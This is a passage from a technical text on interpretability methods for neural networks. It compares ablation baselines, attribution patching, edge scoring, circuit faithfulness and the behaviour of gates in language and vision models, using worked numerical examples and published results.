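How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared zero, mean and swapped values on 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small, using a factual recall task. The first layer's MLP ranked first with all three, although the sizes of the effects differed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for a harder target, the "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 at detecting the backups with zero, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance. A researcher who tried only zero ablation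 would have concluded that single ablations barely detect these heads.

The mean isn't always the better choice. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, so the study used zero and interpreted large effects only as evidence that the network needs the heads' complete output. (A gradient estimate must also assume the same baseline as the ablation, as Dhawan's fly-vision test showed.)

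### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a unit from an intact network tests whether the unit is necessary for a behaviour. The reverse experiment disrupts the whole run, usually by changing the input, and then restores one unit to its original value. If the behaviour returns, restoring that unit's value is sufficient to recover it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two tests estimate different quantities. For an original input x, a corrupted input x′ and a unit u:

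removal (noising) = M(x) − M(x, with u from x′)

restoration (denoising) = M(x′, with u from x) − M(x′)

Suppose two units a and b are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. If M = ab, both units are necessary. Removing a alone on the original input lowers M from 1 to 0, but restoring a alone on the corrupted input leaves M at 0. If M = a + b − ab, either unit is enough. Removing a alone leaves M at 1, but restoring it alone raises M from 0 to 1. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would therefore miss both units in one of these networks.

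The tests give the same answer if the network is linear, and nearly the same answer if the two inputs are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each test and correlated the rankings. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.996. On the John-and-Mary task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the corruption changed the prompt more. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, it fell to 0.15. Prompts that differ more reveal more of what a unit does, but they also make its score depend more on which test the researcher ran.

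*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining them. Its standard for strong evidence is that restoring the proposed components brings the behaviour back, ablating them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all three results also hold on examples the researcher didn't use to find the components.

Even a clear result on necessity can mislead, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, dealt with this by also ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They defined necessity as

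(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

Li and Subramani tested five language models on six tasks, choosing the components for each task by gradient-based attribution. The chosen components were clearly more necessary than random ones on five tasks. But ablating the components chosen for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. These results used zero ablation, and mean ablation led to the same conclusions. The sets for different tasks shared most of their members, largely MLP layers that the models use whatever the task. Showing that a component is necessary for a task is therefore weak evidence that it does anything specific to that task.

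### Total and direct effects

An ordinary ablation measures a unit's total effect, including its effects through all later units. Suppose the unit with activation 5 also feeds a later unit that subtracts 1.2 times this activation from M. The first unit directly adds 10 to M and the later unit subtracts 6, so setting the first unit to zero lowers M by 4.

The researcher isolates the direct effect by setting the first unit to zero while holding the later unit at its value from the normal run. M then changes by −10. The total effect predicts the result of removing the unit, while the direct effect describes what the unit itself sends to the output. If later units compensate, the total effect can be small even when the direct effect is large.

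Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same terms for a change of input. The total effect is then M(x) − M(x′), the indirect effect is the part that passes through the unit, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it. The direct and indirect effects don't generally add up to the total, because the unit's contribution can depend on the state of the rest of the network.

### The number of runs

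Every unit needs its own forward pass. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that a model with L layers of H heads therefore takes L × H ablations per input, or 144 for the language model BERT. Ablating every head takes little compute, but ablating every neuron takes a lot. Li and Subramani studied models with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, using 1,000 training examples per task. Ablating each neuron on each example would have taken at least 229 million passes for each task and model, so they scored neurons with gradients instead.

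Researchers cannot test all 2ⁿ combinations of n units, since even BERT's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. They therefore ablate units one at a time or in groups chosen in advance, and can miss units that matter only in combination.

### States the network never meets

Ablation measures exactly what happens when a unit takes the replacement value, an effect that gradients only approximate. But that value may put the network in a state that no input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

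*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to show how patching can produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose that the joint activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each neuron's value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that patching neurons in this way will eventually produce such points for almost any shape of natural activations, except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

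Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Inside the circle, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is always off, but at (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. The patch has therefore turned on a unit that is off for every real input. Grant and colleagues call such a shift "pernicious", and a shift that doesn't affect later layers "harmless". They add that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim, since a shift with no effect on the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

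In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often patching produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the models' behaviour on those prompts didn't change. They could then switch the pathways off to check which interventions depended on them.

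Interventions that learn which direction to replace were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. When those pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of one such method's successes on a task that required choosing between "he" and "she" came mostly through them. Two standard measures of how far the altered activations lay from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the false successes on this task.

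The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their normal range, but about 30% did in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment that deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen's check is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal, as in the circle example. Their low figure doesn't show that zero ablation is reliable, because they looked at interventions that produced the expected answer. With zero ablation, the more common danger is that an abnormal state makes the output worse and the researcher takes this as evidence that the ablated unit is important.

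### Lost information and false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion removes the unit's information about the current input. Spoofing adds false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or gives later layers contradictory signals that they never received in training. Only the effect of deletion is of interest to a researcher who wants to know what a unit contributes.

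Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. Replacing its output with any constant removes the distinction. But a constant of 10 also gives later layers the signal for a plural subject in every sentence, and the mean, 5, is a value the unit never normally outputs.

Li and Janson solve this by searching for the least harmful constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the unit has the value a on every input. The loss measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model. Optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimises g. Zero ablation and mean ablation each give g at one value, and resampling gives an average of g over many values, so none of these methods can produce a lower average loss than g(a*). Since a* contains no information about the individual input either, Li and Janson attribute all of the loss above g(a*) to spoofing. They find a*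 by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the John-and-Mary task. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference for the rankings because its two prompts share most of their words and so seldom produce contradictory signals.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss, median component |
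|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage that zero ablation does to the median component, and even with mean ablation it accounts for 67%. Optimal ablation also comes closest to the counterfactual ranking, without needing matched prompts. A replacement value taken from a matched prompt can retain some of the unit's information, because it still depends on the original input.

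The choice of replacement value also affects whole circuits. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 Small for the best set of 1,000 connections to keep while ablating all the others. With optimal constants as replacements, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

The choice of replacement value also matters in restoration experiments. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers usually corrupt the words "Eiffel Tower" with random noise and then restore a few layers at a time. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimised constant, which concentrated the effect in fewer layers. The best group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, up from 20.2% with noise, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, down from 7.0%.

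Optimal ablation isn't neutral either. It gives the lowest score that any constant could give, just as adversarial ablation looks for the most harmful replacement. The constant can also contain information about the task, though not about the individual prompt. Constants fitted to John-and-Mary prompts can push the model towards names in general, so a unit that normally does this may look unnecessary. This problem is probably worse for circuits, where the search fits many constants together and they can partly compensate for the missing parts.

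### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

All these methods can score a unit with the rest of the network intact. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) instead ablate many components at once and then work out how much each one mattered. They call this method COAR, for component attribution via regression.

For a given image, they choose 5 or 10% of an image classifier's components at random, set their weights to zero and record the metric, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the network, and fit a linear model by least squares:

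M ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is ablated. The score wᵢ estimates how much ablating component i lowers M when a random selection of other components is also ablated.

Shah and colleagues then used the scores to predict the results of new random ablations. In a classifier with 22,720 components, the predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.65 when 5% of the components were ablated. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.34, the best of the four alternatives they tried. The new ablations resembled the ones used for fitting, which favours COAR, but the scores also predicted the results of larger ablations reasonably well. In a smaller network, where the scores were fitted with 10% of the components ablated, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when 15% were ablated.

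Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit networks. Ablating eight of the 22,720 components cut the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. They don't claim to have removed anything cleanly, and they point out that zeroing weights pushes later activations outside their normal distribution and that COAR predicts the effect of this shift.

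The additive form assumes that ablating a component has the same effect regardless of which other components are ablated. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for modern networks, but defend the assumption by pointing to how well the additive form predicts. However, a correlation of 0.65 means that it explains only about 42% of the variance between ablations on a given image.

The two small networks from the discussion of necessity show how the linear model handles non-additive effects. Suppose each unit is present with probability p, independently of the other. The best linear fit gives each unit a score of p for M = ab, where the network needs both units, and 1 − p for M = a + b − ab, where either is enough. With 5% of units missing, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, close to the 1 and 0 that single ablations would give. With half of them missing, every score is 0.5, so the scores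 don't distinguish the two networks.

A COAR score therefore depends on the fraction of components the researcher chose to ablate. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that additive scores can quantify independent effects, but need higher-order terms to reveal joint effects.

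## When a gradient predicts the effect of an ablation

Ablating every component of a large model separately would take too many forward passes to be feasible. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching estimates the effect of ablating each one from a single gradient. The estimate is exact under a simple condition, but its agreement with real ablations ranges from near-perfect to none.

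### Attribution patching step by step

Fix an input, and let m(z) be the metric when the experimenter sets one component's activation to z and everything downstream recomputes. If z is the current activation and z′ the replacement, the ablation measures m(z′) − m(z). Attribution patching follows the tangent at z instead of the function itself:

m(z′) − m(z) ≈ (z′ − z)·∇m(z)

To compute this for every component, a researcher:

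1. runs the network on the input under study and stores all activations
2. runs it on the second input and stores all activations again
3. runs one backward pass from the metric of the first run and stores the gradient at every activation
4. subtracts current from replacement activations, multiplies by the gradient entry by entry, and adds up the products within each component

Suppose an attention head outputs (2, 1) on the first input and (0.5, 1) on the second, and the gradient is (0.8, −3). The score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × (−3) = −1.2. The metric is more sensitive to the second number in the output, but replacing the head's output doesn't change that number because it is the same in both runs.

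The gradient has to come from the run in which the replacement happens. Kramár and colleagues take it from the original input to estimate the effect of removing a component's activation, while Nanda takes it from the corrupted input to estimate the effect of restoring one. In the earlier example M = ab, both slopes are 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one, so each run's gradient correctly predicts the effect of a replacement in that run but not in the other.

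These three passes cover all components. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates the total at roughly four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so ablating each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

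### Scoring connections

Circuits consist of connections as well as units. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, each head or MLP takes as input the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. The connection, or edge, from unit u to unit v carries u's output. Ablating the edge changes u's output only in the input to v, and every other unit still receives the original output.

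Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call the first-order version edge attribution patching (EAP):

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)·∇ᵥM

∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to the input of v. Each unit has one stored difference and one stored gradient, and combining one unit's difference with another's gradient scores the edge between them, so no further passes are needed to score every edge. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many prompt pairs, keep the k edges with the highest averages and treat them as the circuit.

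The first-order scores of all edges leaving a unit sum to the unit's score, by the chain rule. The scores of all heads in one layer also sum to the score of that layer's attention output. Nanda warns that the scores of heads in different layers can't be added this way, because the later head's activation depends on the earlier one. The effects of real ablations need not add up in any of these cases.

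### When the estimate is exact

Attribution patching is exact if the metric is affine in the component along the path from its current value to the baseline. Affine means that the metric equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of each of the component's entries, so it changes at a steady rate along the path. Attribution patching can also be exact for a curved function, if the function's average slope along the path happens to equal its slope at the start.

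The baseline is part of this condition. Take a unit with an activation of 5 and an average of 4, and suppose that it reaches the metric through a later ReLU unit:

M = 2·ReLU(z − 1)

At z = 5, M is 8 and the slope is 2. Mean ablation moves z to 4, for which the estimate is −2, and M does fall by exactly 2. Zero ablation moves z to 0, for which the estimate is −10, but M falls only by 8 because it stops changing once z drops below 1. The gradient is the same in both cases, and it is exact for one baseline and 25% too large for the other. (Flat stretches like this one, especially in attention, account for one of the two kinds of component that Kramár and colleagues found attribution patching to miss. The other kind has effects that nearly cancel along different routes.)

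Real networks are seldom exactly affine, so the gradient estimate is most likely to be wrong when the replacement is large. Nanda found the estimate decent for head outputs but bad for the residual stream, the running total that all heads and MLPs add to. Replacing that total at one layer replaces the outputs of every earlier unit at once.

Gradient estimates can be exact for each component alone but wrong for a group. If M = ab and a = b = 1, the estimated change in M from removing either unit is −1, which is correct. Adding the two estimates gives −2 for removing both, but M falls by only 1.

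### Weight times gradient

Researchers who score parameters instead of activations can multiply each weight by its gradient. For a ReLU unit this gives the same estimate as attribution patching with a baseline of zero, apart from the sign. Let the unit have inputs x, incoming weights w, no bias and an outgoing weight v that feeds the output directly:

f = v·ReLU(w·x)

While the unit is on, the slope of f with respect to wᵢ is vxᵢ. Multiplying each slope by its weight and adding gives

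Σᵢ wᵢ(vxᵢ) = v(w·x) = v·ReLU(w·x)

This is exactly what the unit adds to the output, so zeroing the unit subtracts this amount from f. When the unit is off, both sides are zero. For example, if w = (2, −1), x = (3, 1) and v = 0.5, the activation is 5 and the contribution is 2.5. The slopes of f with respect to the two incoming weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives 3 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5.

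The outgoing weight alone gives the same number, since its slope is 5 and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A researcher should therefore sum over either the incoming weights or the outgoing ones, because summing over both counts the unit twice.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that the incoming and outgoing sums agree for any hidden unit that is linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU (a ReLU that keeps a small slope when off), however many layers follow it. The incoming sum must include the bias. With a bias of 1, the unit above has an activation of 6 and contributes 3, of which 2.5 comes from the weights and 0.5 from the bias. In a deep network, both sums equal the unit's activation times the gradient with respect to it, which is a first-order estimate of the unit's contribution. The estimate is exact only if the rest of the network is affine in the unit's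 output between its current value and zero.

The length of the gradient has no such connection with the effect of removing the unit. With a single input of 1, the slope of f is v with respect to w and w with respect to v, so the gradient's length is √(v² + w²). This length is √50 for a unit with w = 5 and v = 5 and also for one with w = 7 and v = 1, but the first unit contributes 25 and the second 7. Changing v from 5 to −5 in the first unit changes its contribution to −25 without changing the gradient's length.

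### Estimates against exact ablations

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) tested attribution patching on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It wrote each code one character at a time, so each decision was the choice of a single token. The metric compared that token's logit with the logits of the alternatives. The ablation replaced a head's output at that point with its average over the whole text, and the first-order estimate assumed the same replacement.

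Saha Roy ablated all 1,600 heads at ten decisions on one summary. The gradient estimates and the exact effects correlated at 0.84, and the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 16 of the 20 with the largest exact effects. The rank correlation was only 0.51. Noise probably explains much of the difference. Identical runs varied enough to make effects below 0.14 indistinguishable from zero, and only 71 to 397 heads exceeded that level at any one decision. The order of the other 1,200 or more heads is therefore largely arbitrary, and a rank correlation gives them as much weight as the heads with larger effects.

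A larger comparison covered 1,959 decisions between a code and a similar one that the model had mentioned earlier. Saha Roy ablated 56 heads for each decision, and the median correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.72. The heads were mostly those with the highest estimates, so the comparison can't reveal important heads that the gradient missed. A fault in the program that computed the estimates also stopped the gradient from flowing back through later attention layers. In the test on ten decisions, the same fault cut the correlation from 0.84 to 0.36.

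If gradient estimates match the effects of ablations in one model, that is only weak evidence that they will in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with exact patching effects in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experimenters altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of individual layers. The estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946 in GR00T (rank correlation 0.972) and at 0.089 in π0.5 (rank correlation 0.097).

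In π0.5, the altered directions produced some of the worst errors, with estimates near zero at layers where the exact effect was clearly negative. But leaving these cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. The paper attributes the poor estimates to nonlinear effects that build up over the later layers. The metric could also have contributed, because it is the error that both models were trained to minimise on this dataset, and slopes are small near a minimum. However, the same metric caused no such problem in GR00T.

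*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts a similar split between language models. On the John-and-Mary task, the errors should be small in GPT-2 and large in Pythia-410M, where the second-order term of the Taylor series is too big to ignore.

### Answers to different questions

Some disagreements between gradients and ablations are not caused by curvature. Dhawan's fly-vision test, in which a mismatched baseline spoiled the ranking, also covered other baselines and a second behaviour. The first behaviour is the model's response to moving stripes, and the second is its response to stripes that invert their contrast as they move, which makes the model's output indicate the opposite direction. The correlations below are rank correlations over all 604 classes, averaged over ten trained versions of the model.

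| Baseline in the estimate | Baseline in the ablation | Correlation, first behaviour | Correlation, second behaviour | Strongest 20 connections found in the estimate's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average from other stimuli | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Average from other stimuli | Average from other stimuli | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Signal from the other behaviour | 0.279 | −0.033 | 9.6 |
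| Signal from the other behaviour | Signal from the other behaviour | 0.813 | 0.762 | 11.4 |

The second and third rows use the same gradients but compute the score differently, which raises the correlation from 0.190 to 0.884. For the zero baseline, Dhawan's score is the connection's weight times its gradient. For the other baselines, he subtracts the gradient times the replacement signal, which turns "gradient times signal" into "gradient times the difference between signal and replacement". As with zero and mean ablation, a large, steady signal matters only when the baseline is zero.

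Exact ablations also give different results when their baselines differ. Dhawan measured exact effects by replacing each signal with its average over other stimuli, and again with its average over the test stimulus itself. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.785 for the first behaviour and 0.699 for the second. The correlation of 0.190 is no more evidence against gradients than this difference is evidence that ablation is inaccurate.

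Besides using different baselines, a gradient and an ablation can cover different paths. Saha Roy's faulty gradient kept only the direct path from a head to the output, so it estimated the head's direct effect, while the ablation measured the total effect. The two can also differ in how they are averaged over prompts. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs, but their estimate takes absolute values before averaging so that opposite estimates can't cancel. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its true contribution is 0 but its estimated contribution is 1, even if the estimate for every pair is perfect.

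A researcher should rule out all of these before concluding that a first-order estimate has failed. But they don't explain every failure. In π0.5, both measures used the same replacement and metric, and they still barely agreed.

### Ranking, magnitude and circuit

Claims that gradients "agree" with ablations can also mean different things, such as that the two rank components in the same order or that they give similar effect sizes. If three components have exact effects of 4, 2 and 1, estimates of 8, 4 and 2 rank them correctly but double every effect. If the exact effects are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, estimates of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 are all within 2% but reverse the ranking.

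An ordinary correlation doesn't test magnitude either, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* takes the correlation of 0.946 in GR00T as a sign that the estimates are about the right size, but a correlation can't show that. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tests magnitude directly. It averages the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, then divides that average by the range of the exact effects.

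Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the errors in the predicted sizes of many components' effects tend to have the same sign. Such errors can leave the ranking of components largely intact while making nearly every estimate too high or too low.

Errors in the estimates can also change which heads rank highest. In Saha Roy's comparison of similar codes, the head with the largest average effect (0.64) had an estimate of 0.19, while another head with an effect of 0.28 had an estimate of 0.53. The first head is in the model's last layer, with no attention layers after it, so the faulty gradient can't explain its low estimate. The remaining explanation is the curvature of the few steps between that head and the output.

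Such errors may not matter to a researcher who only wants a shortlist. The eight heads with the largest effects were all among the 40 with the highest estimates. The estimates in the first two rows of Dhawan's table also identify the strongest connections about equally well, despite their very different correlations. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter of this kind. They ablate components one by one, from the highest estimate down, which exposes any estimates that were too high. A component with a wrongly low estimate is a bigger problem because they may stop before reaching it. To limit this risk, they also ablate random groups of the remaining components and work out how large an effect they could have missed.

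Another test is how well a method recovers a known circuit. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which patches each of a network's edges in turn and discards those that make little difference. On three tasks for which other researchers had already published circuits, they measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third, which was surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs. EAP also needed far fewer passes.

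EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues also measured the exact effect of patching every edge in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in these effects. They interpret the slope of the fitted line, 0.531, as evidence that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. However, random errors in the estimates also flatten such a line. If this was an ordinary least-squares fit, the two figures imply that the estimates and the exact effects had about the same spread. There is better evidence that EAP overestimated the effects of a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues moved these gradually towards their replacement values, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the gradient at the start exaggerated the full effect.

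Poor estimates can still recover a published circuit because the circuit only lists which edges belong to it. An edge whose true effect is 2 counts as found whether its estimate is 1 or 4. ACDC also tests each edge after removing others, so its results differ from a ranking by single ablations. The published circuits are themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a match with them is limited evidence.

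Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ask instead whether the circuit works. They keep its edges, replace all others with values from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

Each term is the metric for the circuit, the fully corrupted run or the intact model. On the John-and-Mary task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the units in the published circuit was 0% faithful. A circuit chosen the same way for the year-completion task was 51% faithful. Overlap counts all parts equally, but a circuit may need one part for all the others to work. On a grammar task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP.

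Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and found that neither method was better on every measure. The variant's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and its scores correlated better with those from exact patching. But its ranking of all edges matched the exact ranking less closely than EAP's did, and its errors in the size of the scores were nearly as large as EAP's. The variant did better on faithfulness because it gave high scores to the few edges that the circuit fails without.

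Exact effects don't guarantee a good circuit either. On a task that asks for a word's category, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from exact patching were less faithful than the best ones from the gradient variant. Testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges at once, and neither a gradient nor a single ablation measures the combined effect. Dhawan ran a similar test on the fly model by keeping the highest-ranked classes of connections and setting all the others to zero. When the classes were ranked by their exact individual effects, the model needed a median of 320 of the 604 to reproduce its normal responses on six of eight test clips, compared with all 604 when they were ranked by first-order estimates.

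## Gates, thresholds and saturation

Many parts of a network act as gates, which switch other parts on and off by multiplying their signals. A gate value near zero blocks the signal. First-order estimates can miss a gate almost entirely, and ablation can also miss a component whose signal is blocked by a closed gate.

### One gate, closed and open

Take a gate with a score g that controls a signal v:

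M = s(g)·v, where s(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The logistic function s rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at g = 0. If v = 4 and g = −6, then s(g) is about 0.0025, so the gate lets through about 0.25% of the signal, and M is about 0.01.

Suppose g is 6 on a second input. Patching this value into the first run opens the gate and raises M by 3.98. The slope of M at g = −6 is v·s(g)·(1 − s(g)), or about 0.0099. Multiplying the slope by the change in g, which is 12, gives a first-order estimate of 0.12, which is too small by a factor of 34. Setting g to zero half-opens the gate rather than removing it, and raises M by 1.99.

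So ablation measures the importance of g far better than the gradient does, but it does no better with v. While the gate is closed, setting v to zero changes M by only −0.01, and the gradient gives the same figure because M is linear in v. Both results are correct for this input, but a researcher relying on either would discard a signal that contributes almost 4 whenever the gate is open.

| Intervention | Gate closed (g = −6): real change | Gate closed: first-order estimate | Gate open (g = 6): real change | Gate open: first-order estimate |
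|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move g to the opposite value | 3.98 | 0.12 | −3.98 | −0.12 |
| Set g to 0 | 1.99 | 0.06 | −1.99 | −0.06 |
| Set v to 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −3.99 | −3.99 |

The logistic function is as flat at 6 as at −6, so the gradient doesn't detect the effect of g whether the gate is open or closed. Ablation detects the effect of g in both cases, and fails to detect the effect of v only when the gate is closed.

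To find v, a researcher has to ablate it while the gate is open, either by using an input that opens the gate or by forcing it open. Forcing the gate open and ablating v changes two components at once, which a sweep of single ablations doesn't do. Averaging over inputs can still hide v. If the gate opens on one input in a hundred, setting v to zero lowers M by 0.05 on average, so v ranks below a component that contributes 0.1 on every input. Recording the largest effect as well as the average would reveal v if the dataset includes an input that opens the gate.

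### Why the slope misses the threshold

A derivative depends only on a function's values in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one point. Two functions that coincide around g = −6 have the same slope there, even if one jumps at g = 0 and the other stays flat forever. A smooth gate does leave a trace of its threshold in the slope, here 0.0099 instead of 0, but the trace fades quickly as the gate gets sharper. With s(2g) in place of s(g), the real effect of moving g from −6 to 6 is 4.00 and the estimate is 0.0006. (Second derivatives, or slopes taken at several points along the path, can recover part or nearly all of the effect.)

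When a network has learned to make a decision reliably, training has often pushed the relevant gate far to one side, where the gradient is small. The gradient is therefore a misleading measure of the gate's importance, because it is smallest for the decisions the network makes most firmly.

Scoring the gate's output s(g) instead of its input can be enough to correct the gradient estimate. M is linear in s(g) with a slope of 4, and patching changes s(g) by 0.995, so the estimate is 3.98, which is exact. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after their activation function for this reason. This choice makes the gradient estimate more accurate and doesn't change the result of an ablation. It doesn't help with components further upstream, because their gradients still pass through the flat part of the gate.

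### Gradient PCA on a gate that rarely opens

Parameter gradients shrink in the same way. Let g = wx and v = uy, with weights w = 6 and u = 4. The input x is −1 when the gate is closed and 1 when it is open, and y is always 1. The slopes of M are:

∂M/∂w = s(g)·(1 − s(g))·v·x and ∂M/∂u = s(g)·y

With the gate closed, these slopes are −0.0099 and 0.0025. Suppose another weight in the network has a slope of 1 or −1 on every input. Then w and u together account for 0.01% of the energy in the gradients if the gate never opens in the data, and 1% if it opens on one input in a hundred. Even 1% is small enough for the usual energy cutoff to discard them.

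Nearly all of that 1% belongs to u. Opening the gate raises the slope for u to 0.9975 but leaves the slope for w at 0.0099. Even if the gate is open on half the inputs, w holds less than 0.01% of the energy, although it determines whether the signal gets through. More data therefore helps gradient PCA find the signal but not the gate, unless some inputs leave the gate partly open.

Multiplying each slope by its weight doesn't help much here, though it corrected the ranking in the earlier example of the unused weight. The products for the closed gate have sizes of 0.06 for w and 0.01 for u, but setting w to zero raises M by 1.99.

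### ReLU and SwiGLU

A ReLU unit acts as its own gate. While it is off, the slopes for all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and setting its activation to zero changes nothing. As with v, a researcher learns what the unit does only from inputs that turn it on.

Current language models mostly have gates of a different shape. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a SwiGLU neuron in terms of three weight vectors. Two of them compute a gate score g and a signal v from the same input, and the third determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron's activation is

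Swish(g)·v, where Swish(g) = g·s(g)

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. Swish is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large and positive, so it is flat on one side only. The table compares three gates with v = 4, treating the activation as the metric.

| Gate | g from −6 to 6: real change | Estimate | g from 6 to −6: real change | Estimate |
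|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, s(g)·v | 3.98 | 0.12 | −3.98 | −0.12 |
| ReLU(g)·v | 24 | 0 | −24 | −48 |
| Swish(g)·v | 24 | −0.59 | −24 | −48.6 |

For the closed SwiGLU gate, the estimate has the wrong sign. Swish dips slightly below zero before it rises, so it slopes downwards at g = −6, and a first-order method predicts that raising g lowers the output. For the open gate, the estimate is about twice the real effect because the linear approximation continues below zero where the function levels off.

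Setting g to its baseline of zero closes a SwiGLU gate completely but leaves a logistic gate half open. If the SwiGLU gate starts open, the estimated change from this ablation is −24.3, close to the real change of −23.9.

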